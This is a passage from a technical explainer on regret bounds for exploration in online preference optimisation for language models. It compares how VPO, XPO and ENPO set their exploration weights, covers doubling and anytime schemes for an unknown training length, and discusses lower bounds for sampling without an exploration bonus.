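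Coverability can still be large. If 1,000 policies each always produce a single response, and no two produce the same one, C_cov is 1,000. It falls to about 101 if every policy puts 90 per cent of its probability on the same answers and 10 per cent on a response of its own.

The coefficient limits how often a policy can move to unfamiliar responses. A response counts as unfamiliar until the probabilities that past policies gave it add up to C_cov · q(y). Summed over all rounds, the probability of producing an unfamiliar response is at most 2C_cov. Once a response is familiar, past data contain it often enough to limit the error on it. Xie and colleagues express this with the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC). For each round, they divide the squared average error on the current policy's pairs by the total squared error on past pairs, with a floor under the denominator. The SEC is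 the sum of these ratios. They prove that it is at most of order C_cov log T when the second response comes from a fixed policy.

The SEC corresponds to d(ε) in the VPO proof. With d linear features and whole responses as actions, the SEC is of order d up to logarithms. The logarithm of the number of policies is then also of order d, so the regret is of order d√T, as it is for VPO.

### The bound and its best weight

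The theorem assumes that Π contains π⋆, that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that β|log(π/π_ref)| is at most V for every policy and response. Here L = log(|Π|T/δ) and κ = 1/(8(R + V)e^(2R))². The factor κ converts errors in predicted labels into errors in reward and corresponds to 1/G. The symbol ≲ hides constant factors.

Let Mₜ be the sum, over past rounds, of the mean squared error of πₜ's reward estimate on pairs from that round. The loss of πₜ is no higher than the loss of π⋆, and the argument with Hellinger distances from the VPO proof turns this into

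(optimism pair in round t) + (βκ/(αt)) · Mₜ ≲ βL/(αt) + V√(L/t).

The term βL/(αt) accounts for a wrong policy that fits the labels well by chance. It shrinks as t grows because the bonus includes one more sample each round. The term V√(L/t) appears because XPO estimates the average log-probability of reference responses from t samples.

For the prediction-error pair, the proof uses a free parameter μ, as VPO's does:

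(prediction-error pair in round t) ≤ Iₜ/(2μ) + (μ/2)(V² + Mₜ), where the Iₜ add up to at most the SEC.

The multiple of Mₜ in this bound must be no larger than the one in the bound for the optimism pair. The condition is hardest to meet in the last round, and μ = βκ/(αT) satisfies it throughout. Dropping Mₜ and adding up the rounds gives

Regret(T) ≲ αT · C_cov log T/(βκ) + βL log T/α + V√(TL).

At a fixed α the part with α in the numerator is linear in T, up to a logarithm, and the part with α in the denominator grows only through logarithms. In VPO's bound it is the other way round. The sum is smallest at

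α = β√(κL/(T · C_cov)),

which is of order 1/√T and makes both parts of order √(T · C_cov · L/κ) · log T. The theorem states the corresponding result for the best of the policies from the run: its distance from optimal is at most of order log T · √(C_cov · L/(κT)).

The proof sketch in the main text omits the β in the second part, but the appendix includes it. With β in both places, it cancels from the tuned bound, which agrees with the theorem. If the second part lacked β, the best α would be proportional to √β, and a factor of 1/√β would remain in the regret.

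All of this assumes that training finds the exact minimiser of the loss. Xie and colleagues point out that the bonus makes the objective non-convex even for simple log-linear policies, and they expect the minimisation to get harder as β approaches zero. The objective becomes convex once β is about as large as the reward range, but then the policy can't move far from the reference.

### Converting one weight into the other

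The following comparison is a derivation from the two losses, not a theorem from either paper. In round t, XPO's bonus is a sum of t log-probabilities, so it is roughly αt times their average. VPO multiplies the same average by αβ. XPO with weight α therefore acts in round t like VPO with weight αt/β. Putting in the tuned α gives

t · √(κL/(T · C_cov)),

which climbs from nearly zero to √(κLT/C_cov) in the last round. VPO's best weight is √(8TL/(Gd)). With κ in place of 1/G and C_cov in place of d, these are the same expression apart from a constant and logarithms.

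The conversion also explains why the factor of T moves from the shortfall part of the bound to the overestimate part. VPO's bound allows a shortfall of 2L/α per round, or 2LT/α over T rounds. If the weight is αt/β instead, the shortfall allowed in round t is 2βL/(αt), which adds up to about 2βL log T/α over T rounds. This is one of the two terms in XPO's bound. The overestimate bound depends on the largest weight in the run, αT/β, so αGd/4 becomes αTGd/(4β), which is the other term.

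This example uses the same numbers as for VPO, T = 10,000, L = 10 and Gd = 40, with β = 0.05, and assumes that the same constants apply to both algorithms. VPO's best weight is 141 in every round, and the two terms add up to 2,828. A weight that rises in proportion to t does best growing by 0.044 per round. It stays below 141 for about the first 3,200 rounds and ends at 442. The corresponding XPO weight is α = 0.0022, and the two terms add up to about 8,850.

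The rising weight thus makes the bound about three times as large, a factor of √(log T). Part of this increase is slack in the proof, since the bound allows a shortfall of about 450 in the first round, when the regret can be at most 1.

Both sums in the XPO loss have t terms, so training code that averages over pairs can use XPO's α unchanged, unlike VPO's α. A weight of order 1/√T applies per comparison, while one of order √T applies to the whole dataset.

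XPO's total weight rises during training, but the developer still needs to know T because the slope of the rise contains a factor of 1/√T. A developer who plans a longer run must therefore explore less in each early round.

### Preferences that no single reward explains

VPO and XPO both assume the Bradley-Terry model, which ranks all the responses to a prompt on one scale. A group of labellers may have no such ranking. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A randomly chosen labeller then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle.

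Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, treat such preferences as a game between two policies. Write P(π₁ ≻ π₂) for the probability that a response from π₁ beats one from π₂. The payoff to π₁ is

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

One player picks π₁ to maximise this and the other picks π₂ to minimise it. At the Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by changing policy. The game is symmetric, so both players use the same policy π⋆ and the payoff is 1/2. This policy satisfies the closed-form rule for RLHF, with y's win rate against π⋆ in place of the reward: π⋆(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ π⋆|x)/β).

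The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium:

gap(π) = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂).

By symmetry, this is twice the amount by which the best opponent's payoff exceeds 1/2. In the three-response cycle, ignoring the KL terms, a policy that always answers A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always answers C, so its gap is 2 · (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/3. A policy that picks the three responses equally often has a gap of zero.

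Regret in this game is the total payoff above 1/2 that the best fixed opponent would have collected against the policies used. It can be much smaller than the sum of the gaps. A model that answers A, B and C in rotation has a gap of 1/3 in every round, but over complete rotations no fixed opponent beats it more than half the time, so its regret is zero. Low regret is useful because an even mixture of the T policies has a gap of at most 2 · Regret(T)/T.

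### Exploratory Nash preference optimization

Optimism about rewards does not carry over directly to this setting because a response's win rate changes whenever the model changes, so there is no fixed reward to be optimistic about. The gap also depends on opponents whose responses may be missing from the collected data. Nan and colleagues prove that a standard iterative method without deliberate exploration can have linear regret for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated DPO.

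Their algorithm, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), tries to follow mirror descent, a standard way to approach an equilibrium in small steps. From a current policy π, the exact step is

π_next(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(hβ) · π(y|x)^(1−hβ) · exp(h · P(y ≻ π|x)),

with step size h. This raises the probability of responses that beat the current policy and pulls slightly towards the reference. The theorem sets h = 2β/(1 + 4β²), which is 0.099 at β = 0.05. The win-rate factor in one step then changes the odds between two responses by at most 10 per cent.

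Round t has three parts.

1. ENPO collects t pairs, each with one response from an earlier policy and one from a separate explorer policy. It estimates the win rate of every response collected so far against the current policy, using t fresh comparisons for each.
2. The new policy minimises a squared loss that is near zero for the exact mirror-descent step, minus αₜ times the summed log-probability of t fresh responses from the current policy.
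3. The algorithm chooses the next explorer. It looks for a policy whose responses would reveal the largest disagreement between the new policy and some alternative, relative to their disagreement on the pairs already collected.

ENPO's likelihood term has the opposite sign to XPO's. It raises the probability of the model's own recent responses, whereas XPO's term lowers the probability of reference responses to move the policy away from the reference. The negative average log-probability that the new policy assigns to the old policy's responses equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. The term therefore penalises large steps, and Nan and colleagues describe it as pessimistic. Exploration comes from the explorer, so αₜ is a stabilising weight rather than an exploration weight, but it creates the same kind of trade-off in the bound.

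### ENPO's weight and its bound

The theorem sets αₜ = 2/(γt), where

γ = √(S/(λT)).

S is at least 1 and bounds an SEC for pairs of policies. λ is a constant in the explorer's objective that grows as the square of log T. Since ENPO sums the log-probabilities of t responses in round t, the total weight on their average is

αₜ · t = 2/γ = 2√(λT/S).

This is of order √T and stays constant throughout the run. The shrinking formula 2/(γt) requires knowing T, because γ depends on it.

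| Algorithm | Weight in the theorem | Multiplier on the average log-probability in round t | Its size in round T |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | α of order √T | αβ | order √T |
| XPO | α of order 1/√T | αt | order √T |
| ENPO | αₜ = 2/(γt) | αₜt = 2/γ | order √T |

The table is again a derivation. It ignores logarithms and treats everything except T as fixed. It compares only sizes, because ENPO's term has the opposite sign and appears alongside a squared loss.

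For a general γ, the regret is at most a factor independent of T times

V/β + 16S/γ + 3γλT/8 + (statistical errors).

V is again the bound on β times the log-ratios. With W = 2/γ as the total weight, the two middle terms become 8SW + 3λT/(4W). As in VPO's bound, one term is proportional to the weight, and the other is linear in T at a fixed W and shrinks as the weight grows. With the published γ, the two terms sum to about 16.4√(SλT). A γ about 6.5 times as large would make them equal and reduce the sum to 4.9√(SλT), so the published γ gives the right growth in T but not the best constant.

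The √T rate also requires a stronger assumption than XPO's. The policy class must contain both the equilibrium and the exact mirror-descent step from every policy in the class, except from policies already within about 1/T of equilibrium in KL divergence. When that exception is allowed, the guarantee applies to the best of the policies from the run and their mixture.

S is at most of order log T times a coverability coefficient for pairs of responses. For a single prompt, the formula for C_cov implies that this coefficient is C_cov squared, which is about 3.8 in the two-response example and one million if 1,000 policies each produce a different response.

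A larger practical problem is the number of labels. By round t ENPO has collected t(t + 1) responses, and it compares each one t times with the current policy. Round 100 needs about a million labels, and the first 100 rounds need about 26 million in total. Like XPO, ENPO needs four times as many rounds to halve the guaranteed average regret, but this takes about 256 times as many labels. Nan and colleagues did not try to optimise the batch sizes and left reducing them to future work. Their language-model experiments use a different algorithm, which replaces the search for an explorer with a surrogate that needs less computation.

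### A logarithmic bound with stronger oracles

Nan and colleagues also give a variant, Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO), whose regret grows only as log T. It works with an explicit class 𝒫 of preference functions that contains the true one, and satisfies

Σₜ gap(πₜ) ≤ O(d_𝒫 · log(T|𝒫|/δ)/β).

Here d_𝒫 is an eluder coefficient, which measures how often a preference function that fits past comparisons can still be wrong about new ones. The bound covers the sum of the gaps, so a model that rotated between A, B and C forever would violate it, even though its regret would be zero.

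BENPO gets this rate by using the structure of the KL penalty to turn errors into squared errors, but it requires much more computation. It needs best-response computations and a minimax oracle, which is a procedure that returns the exact equilibrium of an estimated game. For each prompt, it also searches all possible responses for the one with the largest uncertainty bonus. ENPO needs neither a minimax oracle nor an explicit preference model, though it assumes that its two optimisation problems can be solved.

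No weight in BENPO has to grow as √T. Its settings depend on T through a confidence width of 4 log(2T|𝒫|/δ) + λ, where λ is now between 0 and 1. With 1,000 candidate functions and δ = 0.05, planning for 100,000 rounds instead of 10,000 increases this width by about 12 per cent, but multiplies ENPO's total weight by more than three. According to Nan and colleagues, every known algorithm with logarithmic regret for these games relies on a minimax oracle, and it is an open question whether ordinary optimisation oracles are enough.

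## Unknown training length: doubling the horizon and letting the weight grow

If a developer tunes VPO's weight for T₀ rounds but training runs for T rounds, the two terms of the bound that depend on the weight become

½ · √(2LGd) · (T/√T₀ + √T₀).

With the right weight, this part of the bound would have been √(2LGd) · √T. The wrong guess multiplies it by half the sum of √(T/T₀) and √(T₀/T). That factor is 5.05 whether training runs 100 times longer than planned or stops after a hundredth of the planned rounds.

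With L = 10 and Gd = 40 as before, a plan for 10,000 rounds gives a weight of 141. If training continues to a million rounds, the bound is about 142,800, where the right weight would have given 28,300. The weight is too small for such a long run, so VPO may go on missing a good response. If the developer instead plans for a million rounds, sets the weight to 1,414, and runs out of money after 10,000, the bound is 14,300, where the right weight would have given 2,830. This exceeds the trivial limit of 10,000. The large weight led to exploration that would have been useful only later in training.

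XPO has the same factor of 5.05, but in the opposite direction. Its total weight grows in proportion to t, so a run that goes on too long explores too much.

A guess of T that is wrong by a factor of four raises the bound by only 25 per cent, so a developer who can estimate T to within that factor can simply tune for the guess.

Some algorithms hardly depend on T. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) pairs a main policy with an "enhancer", which picks responses whose rewards are most uncertain. T appears in the theorem's settings only inside a logarithm, so planning for a million rounds instead of 10,000 widens the confidence range by about 17 per cent (at δ = 0.05), whereas VPO's weight grows tenfold. But the enhancer needs an explicit measure of uncertainty, which Cen and colleagues designed VPO to avoid because confidence intervals are extremely hard to construct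 for large neural networks.

### Doubling with restarts

An algorithm has an anytime guarantee if its regret bound holds at every T without the algorithm knowing T in advance. The doubling trick turns almost any algorithm with a known-T bound into one with an anytime guarantee. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the trick to a 1995 paper by Auer and colleagues on bandits whose rewards may follow any pattern. They credit a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi with popularising the version in which the horizon literally doubles.

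Applied to VPO, phase m = 0, 1, 2, … goes as follows.

1. Discard all the labels collected so far.
2. Set the phase length to N = 2^m and tune the weight for that length, α = √(8NL/(Gd)).
3. Run VPO for N rounds, or until training stops.

Each phase collects new labels, so the bound can fail in any of them, and the failure probability δ has to cover all the phases together. One way is to give phase m the share δ/((m+1)(m+2)), because these shares add up to at most δ however many phases there are. The logarithm L in phase m then grows by log((m+1)(m+2)). With 1,000 candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, L is 9.9 without the split and 15.9 in the twentieth phase, which ends after about a million rounds. The tuned bound contains √L, so the split raises it by 27 per cent in that phase.

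Leaving this aside, suppose that the algorithm's regret is at most c√N when it is tuned for N rounds. Let K be the phase in which training stops. The earlier phases took 2^K − 1 rounds, so T is at least 2^K. No round has negative regret, so stopping early in phase K cannot make that phase worse than a full one. Adding up the phases gives

Regret(T) ≤ c · (1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2^K)) ≤ c · √2/(√2 − 1) · √(2^K) ≤ 3.42 · c√T.

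The phases form a geometric series, and its sum is a fixed multiple of its last term.

For example, a run of T = 1,000 rounds completes nine phases of 1, 2, 4, …, 256 rounds, which take 511 rounds in total, and stops 489 rounds into a tenth phase planned for 512. The square roots of the ten planned lengths add up to 74.8, and √1,000 is 31.6, so the factor is 2.37. The factor is largest when a run stops just after a new phase begins, as at T = 512, where it is 3.31.

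The developer can also multiply the phase length by some other number b. The factor is then

√(b(b − 1))/(√b − 1).

The factor is smallest at b = (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.62, the square of the golden ratio, where it is 3.33. This is less than 3 per cent below the factor for doubling. The factor rises slowly for larger b, to 3.35 at b = 3 and 3.46 at b = 4. A developer who wants fewer restarts could use b = 10, which raises the factor to 4.39 but cuts the number of phases in a million rounds from 20 under doubling to about seven.

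The phases have to grow in length. If every phase has the same length N, each contributes at most c√N to the regret and there are T/N of them, so the bound is cT/√N, which is linear in T.

Part of the loss comes from restarting itself rather than from a loose proof. Besson and Kaufmann show that if the original regret is at least c√T, the restarted version's regret is at least a fixed multiple of c√T, apart from smaller terms. Their formula gives a multiple of 1.71 for doubling and 1.27 for b = 2.62, although the paper prints 1.71 beside b = 2.62.

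### Phase lengths that suit √T and phase lengths that suit log T

Besson and Kaufmann's main finding is that the right schedule depends on the bound. Geometric phases, in which each length is a fixed multiple of the one before, preserve a √T bound up to a constant. They spoil a log T bound. If each phase of length 2^m has regret of about log 2^m, the total is

log 2 · (0 + 1 + 2 + … + K) = log 2 · K(K + 1)/2,

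which is about (log T)²/(2 log 2). The terms now grow so slowly that the early phases matter almost as much as the last. At a million rounds the sum is 132, compared with 13.8 for log T itself. Besson and Kaufmann prove that the extra logarithm is unavoidable if the original regret really is of order log T. A developer should therefore not apply geometric restarts to algorithms such as the one in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

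For log T, the remedy is to let the phases grow much faster. Suppose phase m ends at round 2^(2^m), which gives end points of 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. The logarithm of the end point doubles each time, so the sum of logarithms is geometric again. Each end point is the square of the one before, so the current phase is planned to end by round T². The logarithm of its end point is therefore at most 2 log T, and the logarithms for all the phases add up to at most 4 log T. Auer and Ortner used this schedule in 2010 with a constant of about 8.

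The squaring only doubles a log T bound, but it turns a √T bound into one of order T. For a √T algorithm with these phases, Besson and Kaufmann prove an upper bound of order T and a lower bound of order T^(1/4). They leave open which bound is closer to the true regret, and they suspect that some schedule of this fast-growing kind can preserve √T.

For VPO with its tuned weight, the two-response example rules out phases that end at 2^(2^m). This is a calculation from the example, not a result in either paper. Suppose one phase ends at round N and the next is planned to end at N². With the constants above, the weight α for the new phase is about 1.4N. If the rare response is the worse one, VPO keeps producing it for about 15α rounds on average, or about 22N. A run that stops at round T = 2N has therefore almost certainly produced the worse response throughout its last N rounds, at a regret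 of 0.80 per round. The total regret is about 0.4T, however large N is. VPO's regret from exploration comes at the start of a phase, and a phase planned for N² rounds must run for far more than N rounds before that regret is small relative to its length.

### The price of restarting in RLHF

Each restart in RLHF discards labels that somebody paid for, whereas in a simulated bandit it wastes only computing time. Cen and colleagues start by observing that good preference data are expensive and slow to collect. With doubling, a run of 10,000 rounds ends with 8,191 labels discarded and 1,809 in use. Even at the end of a phase, when the share in use is highest, it is only about half of all the labels bought.

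Each restart discards the policy as well as the labels. In the two-response example where the rare response is worse, every restart sends the model back to a response it had already learned to avoid. Over 10,000 rounds, choosing the worse response adds about 1,780 to the regret if the developer knows T, and about 4,400 with doubling.

Very short phases also have no useful guarantee. With L = 10 and Gd = 40, a phase needs more than 800 rounds to have one, so the first ten phases (1,023 rounds in all) do not. Besson and Kaufmann recommend making the first phase much longer than the number of options, and use 200 rounds for nine options.

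Restarting increases regret less if the developer only wants a good final model. The last complete phase contains at least about a quarter of all the rounds so far, and the developer can pick the best policy from it. If that phase has N rounds, its average regret is at most c/√N, which is about 2c/√T at worst. Restarting therefore increases the bound by at most a factor of two, compared with 3.42 for the total regret.

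Examples of doubling in RLHF itself are hard to find, but papers in neighbouring fields still use it.

- *Learning to Lead* (2025) applies it to an algorithm that steers strategic agents and obtains regret of order √T · (log T)³. Dummy rounds between phases keep the agents from exploiting the changeover.
- *Optimistic Regret Bounds for Online Learning in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses phases to remove T from the step size and exploration settings. Its bounds also depend on quantities that the algorithm never observes, and the high-probability versions needed extra work.
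- Karzand and Bresler (2025), in *Optimal Sequential Recommendations*, rely on it for an algorithm that recommends each item to a user at most once. The horizon helps to determine how many kinds of item are worth exploring at all, so there is no single weight that could grow instead.

### Keeping the labels

Each phase could start with a new weight but keep all the old labels. Besson and Kaufmann test a version of this in an appendix, and it does better than restarting in their simulations. They conjecture a similar regret bound but could not prove one for a general algorithm, because the old data come from choices that the newly tuned algorithm might not have made.

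VPO's proof is detailed enough to settle the matter for that method. Cen and colleagues' appendix treats only a constant weight, but the derivation below uses its steps for a weight that can grow. Let αₜ be any non-decreasing sequence of weights, and let r_t minimise ℓ(r, Dₜ₋₁) − αₜJ⋆(r), where Dₜ₋₁ contains all labels so far.

**Splitting the regret.** The split into shortfall and overestimate only requires πₜ to be the best policy for r_t. It holds for any weight.

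The shortfall in round t is at most (2/αₜ) · (L − Eₜ), where Eₜ is the sum of H²ₛ(r_t) over the earlier rounds s. Only the weight αₜ appears because the proof compares the loss of r_t with the loss of r⋆ within a single round.

The bound on how well a wrong reward function can fit the labels by luck holds however the algorithm uses past data to choose the pairs, so it applies equally to labels from rounds with a smaller weight. It also covers all rounds at once, so δ need not be split between phases.

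The part of the proof that deals with the overestimate doesn't use the weight, so it still gives d/(2μ) + μGE + √(dT) + Cd, where E is the sum of all the Eₜ.

For each round, the shortfall bound now contains the past-error term −2Eₜ/αₜ, and the overestimate bound contains +μGEₜ. Their sum is at most zero if αₜμG ≤ 2 in every round. This condition is hardest to meet in the last round, when the weight is largest, so the proof can set μ = 2/(α_T·G). This value depends on T, but μ appears only in the proof, so the developer never has to compute it.

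The result is

Regret(T) ≤ 2L · Σₜ 1/αₜ + α_T · Gd/4 + √(dT) + Cd,

which reduces to equation 53 (with μ and ε set as before) when the weight is constant. The shortfall depends on all the weights used so far and the overestimate only on the last one.

The weight can also rise in steps, with αₜ = a√(2^m) in rounds 2^m to 2^(m+1) − 1, while the learner keeps all the labels. Whenever training stops, the sum of 1/αₜ is at most 2.42√T/a and the last weight is at most a√T. With a = 4.39√(L/(Gd)), the first two terms total at most 1.56 times their value under the best weight for a known T. Keeping the labels thus more than halves the factor of 3.42.

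### A weight proportional to √t

There is no reason to wait for the end of a phase before raising the weight. Set αₜ = a√t. The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T, so the first two terms are at most

(4L/a + aGd/4) · √T.

The best constant is a = 4√(L/(Gd)), which gives a bound of 2√(LGdT). The known-T bound is √(2LGdT), so not knowing T increases the bound by a factor of √2. The rising weight passes the known-T optimum halfway through the run and ends at √2 times that optimum.

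The weight still depends on T through d, which contains a logarithm of T. To remove this dependence, the developer can use αₜ = 4√(Lt/(G·dₜ)), where dₜ is the value of d at horizon t. This weight never decreases, since t grows faster than its logarithm, and the same calculation applies. The factor of √2 therefore holds without an extra logarithmic factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every T simultaneously.

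| Rule for the weight | Old labels | Worst factor | First two terms at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, tuned to a known T | kept | 1 | 2,828 |
| Doubling with restarts | discarded | 3.42 | 8,670 |
| Raised in steps | kept | 1.56 | 4,140 |
| Proportional to √t | kept | 1.42 | 4,000 |

The table uses L = 10 and Gd = 40, and the restart row does not account for splitting δ. With these constants the last rule is αₜ = 2√t, which is 2 in the first round, 141 in round 5,000 and 200 in round 10,000.

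Given these factors, a constant weight tuned to a guess of T has a better bound than doubling if the guess is within a factor of about 44 of the true value, and a better bound than the √t rule if it is within a factor of 5.8. So doubling is worthwhile only for a developer with almost no idea of T, and even then the √t rule is better.

In the two-response example, a growing weight lets VPO return to a response it stopped choosing because of unlucky labels. With a constant weight, it may never do so. With αₜ = 2√t, the bonus keeps rising while the evidence stays the same. If a rare response has lost ten more comparisons than it has won, VPO avoids it until about round 260 and then tries it again. If the response really is worse, these repeated trials add about 2,450 to the regret over 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,780 for the known-T weight and roughly 4,400 for doubling.

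If every round collects M comparisons, the same argument gives αₜ = 4√(LMt/(Gd)). The weight then depends only on Mt, the number of labels collected so far, which the developer always knows. In training code that averages the loss over pairs, the equivalent weight falls as one over the square root of the number of pairs. With the constants above, it is 0.2 at 100 pairs and 0.02 at 10,000.

The rule removes T from the formula but leaves L, G and d. A wrong constant raises the bound by as much as before. For instance, using √t instead of 2√t raises the bound in the table from 4,000 to 5,000.

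### Published theorems with a growing weight

Published proofs exist for close relatives of VPO. Like the bound derived above, the bound in Hung and colleagues' linear-bandit theorem has one term containing the sum of 1/α(t), another containing α(T), and a third that does not involve the weight.

They also cover generalised linear bandits, in which the average reward is a curved function of a linear score. One example is win-or-lose feedback through a logistic curve, which includes comparisons if the score is a difference between two responses. For these bandits, their algorithm multiplies the bonus by another slowly growing factor, such as 1 + log t, when it chooses an action. By the theorem, the regret bound is of order α(T) log T if α(t) grows faster than √t, and of order log T times the sum of 1/α(t) if it grows more slowly. Among powers of t, only the square root gives a bound of order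 √T log T.

*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) also uses α(t) = √t, with a neural network predicting the rewards. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs*, use it for tasks with many steps and prove regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. They call the method parameter-free because √t needs no tuning. Their analysis, much like XPO's, assumes that a non-concave objective can be maximised exactly.

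None of these theorems covers preference pairs or a KL penalty, so the anytime bound for VPO remains a derivation.

In 2020 experiments on linear bandits, Hung and colleagues tested an untuned √t weight over 50 trials of 30,000 rounds, with ten options. On one test problem, its average final regret was 186, compared with 541 for LinUCB, a standard method that adds a confidence margin to each estimate. LinUCB had a much lower median regret, 15 compared with 179, but it sometimes failed badly, and its regret at the 95th percentile was 3,047, compared with 275 for the growing weight. Steady exploration adds some regret in every run but prevents the rare large failures, which fits the behaviour in the two-response example. The problem had only three features, though, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

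The log t weight of Liu, Hsieh and colleagues can also be used without knowing T or the gap between the options in advance, because one version of their algorithm estimates the gap from confidence intervals as it runs. These intervals are easy to compute for a short list of separate options.

### Whether the same works for XPO and ENPO

XPO's total weight in round t is αt/β in VPO's terms. To make that total grow as √t, XPO's own weight must shrink as αₜ = a/√t. The proof of Xie and colleagues appears to allow this. In round t, the bound on the optimism pair becomes

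βL/(a√t) + V√(L/t) − (βκ/(a√t)) · Mₜ,

up to constant factors. The multiple of Mₜ is smallest in the last round, so μ = βκ/(a√T) satisfies the condition throughout, and adding up the rounds gives

Regret(T) ≲ a√T · C_cov log T/(βκ) + βL√T/a + V√(TL).

All three terms grow as √T, apart from logarithms. Their L contains T because the proof adds up failure probabilities over T rounds. Giving round t the share δ/(t(t + 1)) of the total failure probability removes the need to know T in advance, but roughly doubles the log T inside L.

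This anytime version has a slightly better bound than XPO with the best constant weight. Its tuned bound is of order √(T · C_cov · L · log T/κ), whereas the published one has a factor of log T outside the root. Letting the total weight grow as √t avoids much of the loss from letting it grow linearly. With the numbers used earlier and β = 0.05, αₜ = 0.1/√t reduces the two main terms from 8,850 to 4,000. Like the result for VPO, this is a derivation, and nobody appears to have tested it on a language model.

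ENPO is harder to judge, although restarts do work for it. A single opponent fixed for the whole run can do no better than the best opponent chosen separately for each phase, so the regret over the run is at most the sum of the phase bounds. The general bound for any γ also covers a phase that stops early. Restarts add few labels, because a phase of N rounds needs about N⁴/4 of them and all the earlier phases together need only about 7 per cent as many as the last one.

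For a growing weight, the natural change is to replace T with t in ENPO's γ. If the weights entered the bound round by round, as they do for VPO, the two middle terms would rise only from 16.4√(SλT) to about 16.8√(SλT). But ENPO's proof has a different structure, and someone would have to check that its cancellations still work when the weight changes. An anytime theorem would also have to state the exception for policies within about 1/T of equilibrium without using T.

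## The factors in front of the square root of T

A weight that grows as √t removes T from the formula, but the conversion factor G remains in both the formula and the regret bound. In the theorem of Cen and colleagues, G appears as the factor exp(2C + C/β) in front of √(κdT), where C bounds the length of the reward's weight vector, d is the number of features, and κ is the largest ratio of the calibration policy to the reference policy. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is e¹², or about 160,000. If each round adds at most 1 to the regret, the theorem improves on the trivial bound of T only when T exceeds e²⁴·κd, roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁰·κd. At β = 0.05, the threshold is about 10¹⁹·κd.

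The same factor divides the exploration weight. With T = 10,000, d = 10, κ = 1 and β = 0.1, the theorem's weight is about 0.00006, far below the 0.01 and 0.1 that Cen and colleagues tried on language models. A developer who used this weight would be running something very close to DPO with no bonus.

### Where the exponentials enter VPO's proof

Written out, the conversion factor is

G = (3 + e^(2C))² · e^(2C/β) · κ.

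The factor (3 + e^(2C))² comes from the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve. Rewards lie between −C and C, so the rewards of two responses can differ by up to 2C, and the slope of the curve can fall to about 1/(3 + e^(2C)). An error in reward can then be 3 + e^(2C) times as large as the error in win probability it causes. Reward gaps of 0 and 1 give win probabilities of 50 and 73 per cent, which can be told apart with a few dozen labels. Gaps of 9 and 10 give 99.988 and 99.995 per cent, and telling those apart takes about 3,000 times as many labels, judged by the squared Hellinger distance.

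The factor e^(2C/β) · κ arises because VPO never labels responses drawn from the calibration policy. Both responses in a pair come from an earlier policy πₛ, so Cen and colleagues multiply the error on those pairs by the largest ratio of π_cal to πₛ. The closed-form rule can make a response up to e^(2C/β) times less likely than it is under the reference policy, which is a factor of about 5 × 10⁸ at C = 1 and β = 0.1. A response that the calibration policy often produces may therefore be almost absent from the labelled data.

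The regret bound contains √G, which halves both exponents. In the example, the flat curve contributes a factor of about 10 and the policy ratio about 22,000, so the small β causes nearly all of the increase in the bound.

### Lower bounds for passive sampling

A large factor in an upper bound may come from a loose proof. However, Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and has no exploration bonus, can need T exponential in 1/β. For every β below about 0.087, there is a problem with two responses on which, with constant probability, every policy it produces stays at least 1/8 below the optimum until T exceeds ½ · exp(1/(8β)).

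The proof relies on a reference policy that rarely produces the better response. The KL penalty limits how rare that response can be and still be worth finding, because moving to a response with reference probability p incurs a penalty of about β log(1/p). Suppose the better response has an advantage of 1/2 and p = exp(−1/(4β)). The penalty is then about 1/4, which leaves a gain of about 1/4 in every round. A model that samples from the reference policy needs about ½ · exp(1/(4β)) rounds to produce the better response once. As β falls, rarer responses become worth finding, and sampling from the reference policy takes longer to find them.

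At β = 0.05 the proposition guarantees failure for only six rounds, and at β = 0.01 for about 134,000. It also uses a different reference policy for each β. With a fixed reference policy, the wait is about 1/(2p) rounds however small β is. The upper bound that Wang and colleagues prove for sampling without a bonus is consistent with the proposition, since it contains a factor of e^(2/β)/β.

Nan and colleagues prove the counterpart in preference games for INPO, a standard iterative mirror-descent method that explores only through its own samples. If INPO collects n samples per round and 4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β)), then on their worst-case problem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap stays above a constant in every round and the regret is linear. Larger batches don't help, because the condition depends on the total number of samples.

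Learning can be much easier with real models than in the worst case. Nan and colleagues ran INPO at β = 0.0025, where e^(1/(4β)) is about 10⁴³. Within three rounds, INPO raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 35 to 54 per cent. The model may still have been far from equilibrium, but training on its own samples clearly improved its responses.

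### How XPO removes the exponential in 1/β

XPO avoids the ratio e^(2C/β) because its second response comes from the policy that calibrates its bonus. Its bound still contains the factor (V + R) · e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards and V bounds β times the log-ratios. The bound also depends on coverability, which is at most 2 in the problem on which online DPO fails.

When β is not in an exponent, a developer can let β shrink as T grows and get a guarantee for the plain reward, with no KL penalty. At β = 1/√T, VPO's factor would be exp(2C + C√T), which makes its bound useless. XPO's advantage depends on the policy class, though. Xie and colleagues note that the log-ratio assumption alone limits coverability only to about exp(V/β), so a sufficiently varied class could make XPO's factor exponential in 1/β too.

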